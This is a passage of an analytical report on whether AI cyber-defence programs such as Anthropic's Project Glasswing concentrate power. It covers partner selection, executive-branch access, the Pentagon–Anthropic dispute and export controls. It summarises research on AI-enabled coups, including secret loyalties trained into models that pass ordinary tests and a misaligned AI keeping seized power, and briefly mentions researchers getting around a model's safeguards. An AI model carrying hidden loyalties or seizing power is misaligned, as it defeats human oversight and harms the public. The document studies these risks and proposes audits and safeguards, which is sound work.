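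Beall's aims can also undermine one another. He wants the Pentagon to become "twice as lethal at half the cost", which may make Chinese officials doubt that America wants a bargain. Congress could at least keep safeguards from falling behind adoption by releasing money for new military AI systems only when the testing center has enough staff and computing power to examine those systems' models.

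## Do these programs concentrate power?

A defensive program can concentrate power even if it doesn't change how fast AI advances. Companies gain influence when they choose whom to protect and become hard to replace. A president may gain AI systems that legislatures, courts and local governments lack. Countries whose firms get the best models first may gain leverage over countries that have to wait.

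### Companies that choose whom to protect

Anthropic decides who joins Project Glasswing. For its June expansion, it chose organisations where an attack could be catastrophic, many of them suppliers of software that others rely on. This is a sensible way to reduce harm, but it favours large organisations. A security company with Mythos also has an advantage over a smaller rival without it. Two of the launch partners, Amazon and Google, are among Anthropic's largest investors. Anyone choosing members would probably include them, because they run much of the world's cloud computing. Outsiders can't judge the June choices this way, because Anthropic didn't name the roughly 150 new members or their countries, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*.

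The US government has also influenced who gets access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to an earlier expansion, citing security and computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The argument affected who could start searching for flaws that spring, but most of it took place in private.

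Customers can also find a supplier hard to replace. A power company that has used one model for a few years will have trained its staff on it, connected it to its alarms and written procedures around it. When the Pentagon decided to stop using Anthropic's products, it allowed up to 180 days to remove them. That is almost as long as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which was about seven months. So a customer may still depend on a supplier after the supplier has lost its lead.

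The security technologist Bruce Schneier complains that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for what the program achieves. He called the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. After the first progress report, he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data", and that it was a big problem for the company to withhold details and just say "trust us".

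Anthropic has partly addressed this complaint. In May it began letting partners share their findings with other security teams and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*. It also publishes a ledger of its open-source findings, which is detailed enough for VulnCheck to dispute the number of fixes. But outsiders still can't check the much larger total from its survey of partners.

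Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's results suggest Mythos was much better than an older Anthropic model, but they don't include a comparison with competitors' models from the same period. Whether Mythos is better affects Anthropic's influence, because officials who believe only one company can protect them will be reluctant to upset it.

### The executive branch gets access first

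President Trump's June executive order on frontier models assigns work to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the signed version added the commerce secretary to the consultations. All of them answer to the president. Congress and the courts, which are supposed to check these agencies, have no comparable technical staff.

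Access has been uneven inside the executive branch as well. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, didn't have Mythos Preview. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending military and intelligence ones, already did. Axios couldn't establish why, though CISA's staff cuts may have played a part.

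### Replacing the people who might refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe the most extreme danger from unequal access, which is that someone could use AI to seize power. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out, and the lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need to persuade people in those roles to cooperate.

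Davidson and colleagues describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders might build an AI workforce that obeys only them. Someone might train a secret loyalty into a model, which could pass ordinary tests and serve that person later. Or a few people might keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than any opponent. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects most likely to try, and think a seizure of power could happen even in an established democracy.

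The fewer people an illegal order needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse or expose it. In an invented example, an order needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all of them go along is 0.6%. If AI reduces the group to five, the chance rises to 77%. The true figures could be very different, because real people influence one another and a plotter would pick loyal ones.

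Adding more copies of an AI model doesn't restore the lost protection, because they would probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. A model that reliably refused such orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened official. But one person who secretly changed its training could corrupt every copy.

Defensive systems deserve particular attention because they need wide access. An AI that protects a whole government's networks may have to read traffic, lock accounts and disconnect machines within seconds. Someone who controlled it could use the same powers to read the opposition's messages or lock legislators out of their accounts before a vote. They could claim to be containing an attack, and the public might not learn otherwise for days.

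The argument is mainly about future systems. Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking. Even with such AI, plotters would need a way to use physical force. A tool that searches code for flaws gives them little help. Agents that can act across many networks and take instructions from a few people pose a much greater danger.

This danger also overlaps with that of an AI acting on its own. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power and couldn't easily have people supervise it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself.

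### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested who may limit a government's use of AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. In February he gave the company three days to agree.

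When Anthropic refused, Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger the department's systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses the new terms |
| March 3–6 | Hegseth applies the label; the Pentagon orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| April | Reporters learn that the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, is using Mythos Preview |
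| June | Parts of the NSA lose access to Mythos 5 |
| August 27 | A federal judge in California strikes down one form of the label |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds another form by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, reported on November 20 that the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear Anthropic's case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defence work. The California ruling doesn't prevent this, because the Pentagon used two separate legal powers and the California judge considered only one.

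The courts also disagreed about the facts. The California judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Washington majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

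Both sides were warning about concentrated power. A company that can change a model the army relies on could, in effect, veto military operations that elected leaders have approved. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) cites the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman on an underlying problem, that contracts rather than laws or regulations increasingly set the rules for military AI. If Congress legislated on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the limits would depend much less on what a company and a defence secretary could agree on.

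The quarrel made the supply of defensive tools unpredictable. In April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview while the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Later that month, it reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label. In June, some NSA teams lost access to the newer Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official confirmed in September that the ban stood, despite the commerce secretary's comments. An NSA team planning a year-long search for flaws in military software couldn't have known whether it would keep its best tool. Nobody has shown that any network went unprotected as a result, and the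 Pentagon could still buy from other AI companies.

### A state without AI also loses power

Power would still end up unevenly spread if governments were kept from using AI. Vaintrob argues that officials without AI skills struggle to oversee the companies that have them. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would also gain power, since they will use AI whether or not legislators are comfortable with it.

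In June, for example, the government imposed export controls three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's center for frontier models later agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but without its own testers, the government would have had to choose between Anthropic's word and Amazon's.

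This is a strong argument for giving governments AI skills, but not for putting all of those skills in the executive branch. If an agency can test a model and Congress can't, Congress depends on the agency much as an agency without testers depends on an AI company.

### Countries that wait their turn

American organisations got Mythos first. In April, American banks were using it while European and British banks waited for access, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Euro-area finance ministers met to discuss the model while none of their governments had access, The Next Web reports. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported at the start of June that the EU's cybersecurity agency was the first EU body to get access.

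The June expansion came eight weeks after the launch, so if the adaptation buffer lasts eight months, the new participants had missed almost a quarter of it. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries involved. All of them are friendly to the United States, and none are in Africa or Latin America.

Some of the protection reaches countries outside the program anyway. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a clinic in Kenya gets the same update as a bank in New York. But nobody in Project Glasswing is likely to search the software that runs Kenya's tax office or a local hospital's records, so countries outside the program have to protect that kind of software themselves.

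Foreign defenders with access can also lose it suddenly. DW reports that the June export controls barred even Anthropic's own foreign staff from access. Because Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Glasswing members had been using Mythos 5 for only three days. Two weeks later, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other members, including those abroad.

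*Shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes the reaction in Europe, where politicians had long feared an American "kill switch". The EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside. Days earlier, the European Commission had announced a plan to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan involves an estimated €422 billion of investment, and the Commission hasn't confirmed how to finance it. Even if the plan succeeds, it will come too late for any threat that arrives in the next few years.

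Smaller powers could get help sooner by cooperating. A German member of the European Parliament suggested pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Such a group could share the flaws it found and bargain jointly for access. Washington also has a reason for restraint. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control may bring leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI.

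### Several suppliers and open tools

Competition reduces the power of any one company. Payment Expert (2026) reports that when European banks lacked access to Mythos, OpenAI wrote to the European Commission and member states to offer its support. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers, so that someone who tampers with one model doesn't gain control of every system.

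The leading suppliers are American, so the US government can restrict them all. In June it restricted Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A European hospital that had contracts with both companies could have lost access to the newest model from each.

Open-weight models and free defensive tools avoid this, because nobody can recall a copy already on a hospital's own computers. Hugging Face's staff fell back on an open-weight model in July. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, suggests that Europe concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, which need less electricity and smaller data centres.

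Open-weight models are some months behind the best ones, and attackers can use them too. Researchers also can't reliably detect a secret loyalty by inspecting a model, even when its parameters are public. Open models therefore work best for routine jobs that don't need the strongest model, and as a reserve that keeps basic defences running if a supplier withdraws.

### Rules, audits and independent experts

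Publishing the rules for choosing partners would take little effort. A company or government could state what applicants must prove, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. It could also publish the number of members by country and sector without naming them, since a list of everyone with a powerful hacking model would help thieves choose targets. A president could still override published rules, but the override would be easier to notice.

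Outside audits could check the numbers Schneier distrusts. An auditor could take a random sample of reported flaws, check whether they are real and ask the software's maintainers whether they have fixed them. Checking for secret loyalties is much harder, because the auditor would need the finished model and records of who changed its training data and instructions. Voluntary arrangements like METR's review of internal AI systems depend on the companies' cooperation. Contracts for defensive systems with wide network access should therefore require audits, and neither the supplier nor the agency using the system should choose the auditor alone.

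Legislatures need their own experts to understand such audits. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it closed the office to save about $20 million a year. A similar sum today would be twice the budget of the executive branch's center for testing frontier models. Congress could require suppliers to give its experts access to any model that federal agencies use for defence.

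Courts could use independent experts too, and American federal judges can already appoint them. In the Anthropic case, one important question was whether the company could change Claude so that it stopped doing military work. The Pentagon's stated reasons came largely from a memo written by one of its own officials. An independent expert could have examined how the department installs and updates the model, and whether staff would notice a change. Judges might still have deferred to the Pentagon on national security, but they would have had better evidence about the technology.

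### Limits and local control

Engineers can write some limits into the defensive systems themselves. A government-wide monitor might disconnect an infected computer for 24 hours on its own but need a judge's approval to read the messages on it. Parliament and the courts could run their own monitors, so that nobody in the executive could lock them out of their networks. Every instruction to these systems could go into a record that staff can't delete and that an independent inspector sees immediately.

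Whoever controls the computers may also be able to remove these limits. One answer is to require two digital keys for any change to the rules, one held by the agency and the other by an independent body. A missing signature could block an urgent repair, much as it could cause trouble under Buterin's proposed chip approvals. An emergency exception that expires after a few hours would help. The rules would also need legal force, because a president could replace the official who holds the second key.

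Buterin prefers decentralised defence, which goes further by leaving as little as possible for anyone to capture. If every hospital and town controls its own protection, nobody can switch it all off or turn it against the public. But a town with two water operators can't run a modern defence by itself. A workable compromise is to develop tools centrally and let local operators decide what to install and when to disconnect. They would still have to trust the developer's updates, so the audits matter.

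Some defences create much less dependence on the supplier than others. A patch keeps working after the supplier withdraws the model that found the flaw, and so does a library rewritten in a safer language. A monitoring service may stop the same day, and it gives whoever runs it a view of everything on the network. A government worried about concentrated power could therefore accept outside help with repairs fairly freely and save its strictest conditions for systems that watch and act continuously.
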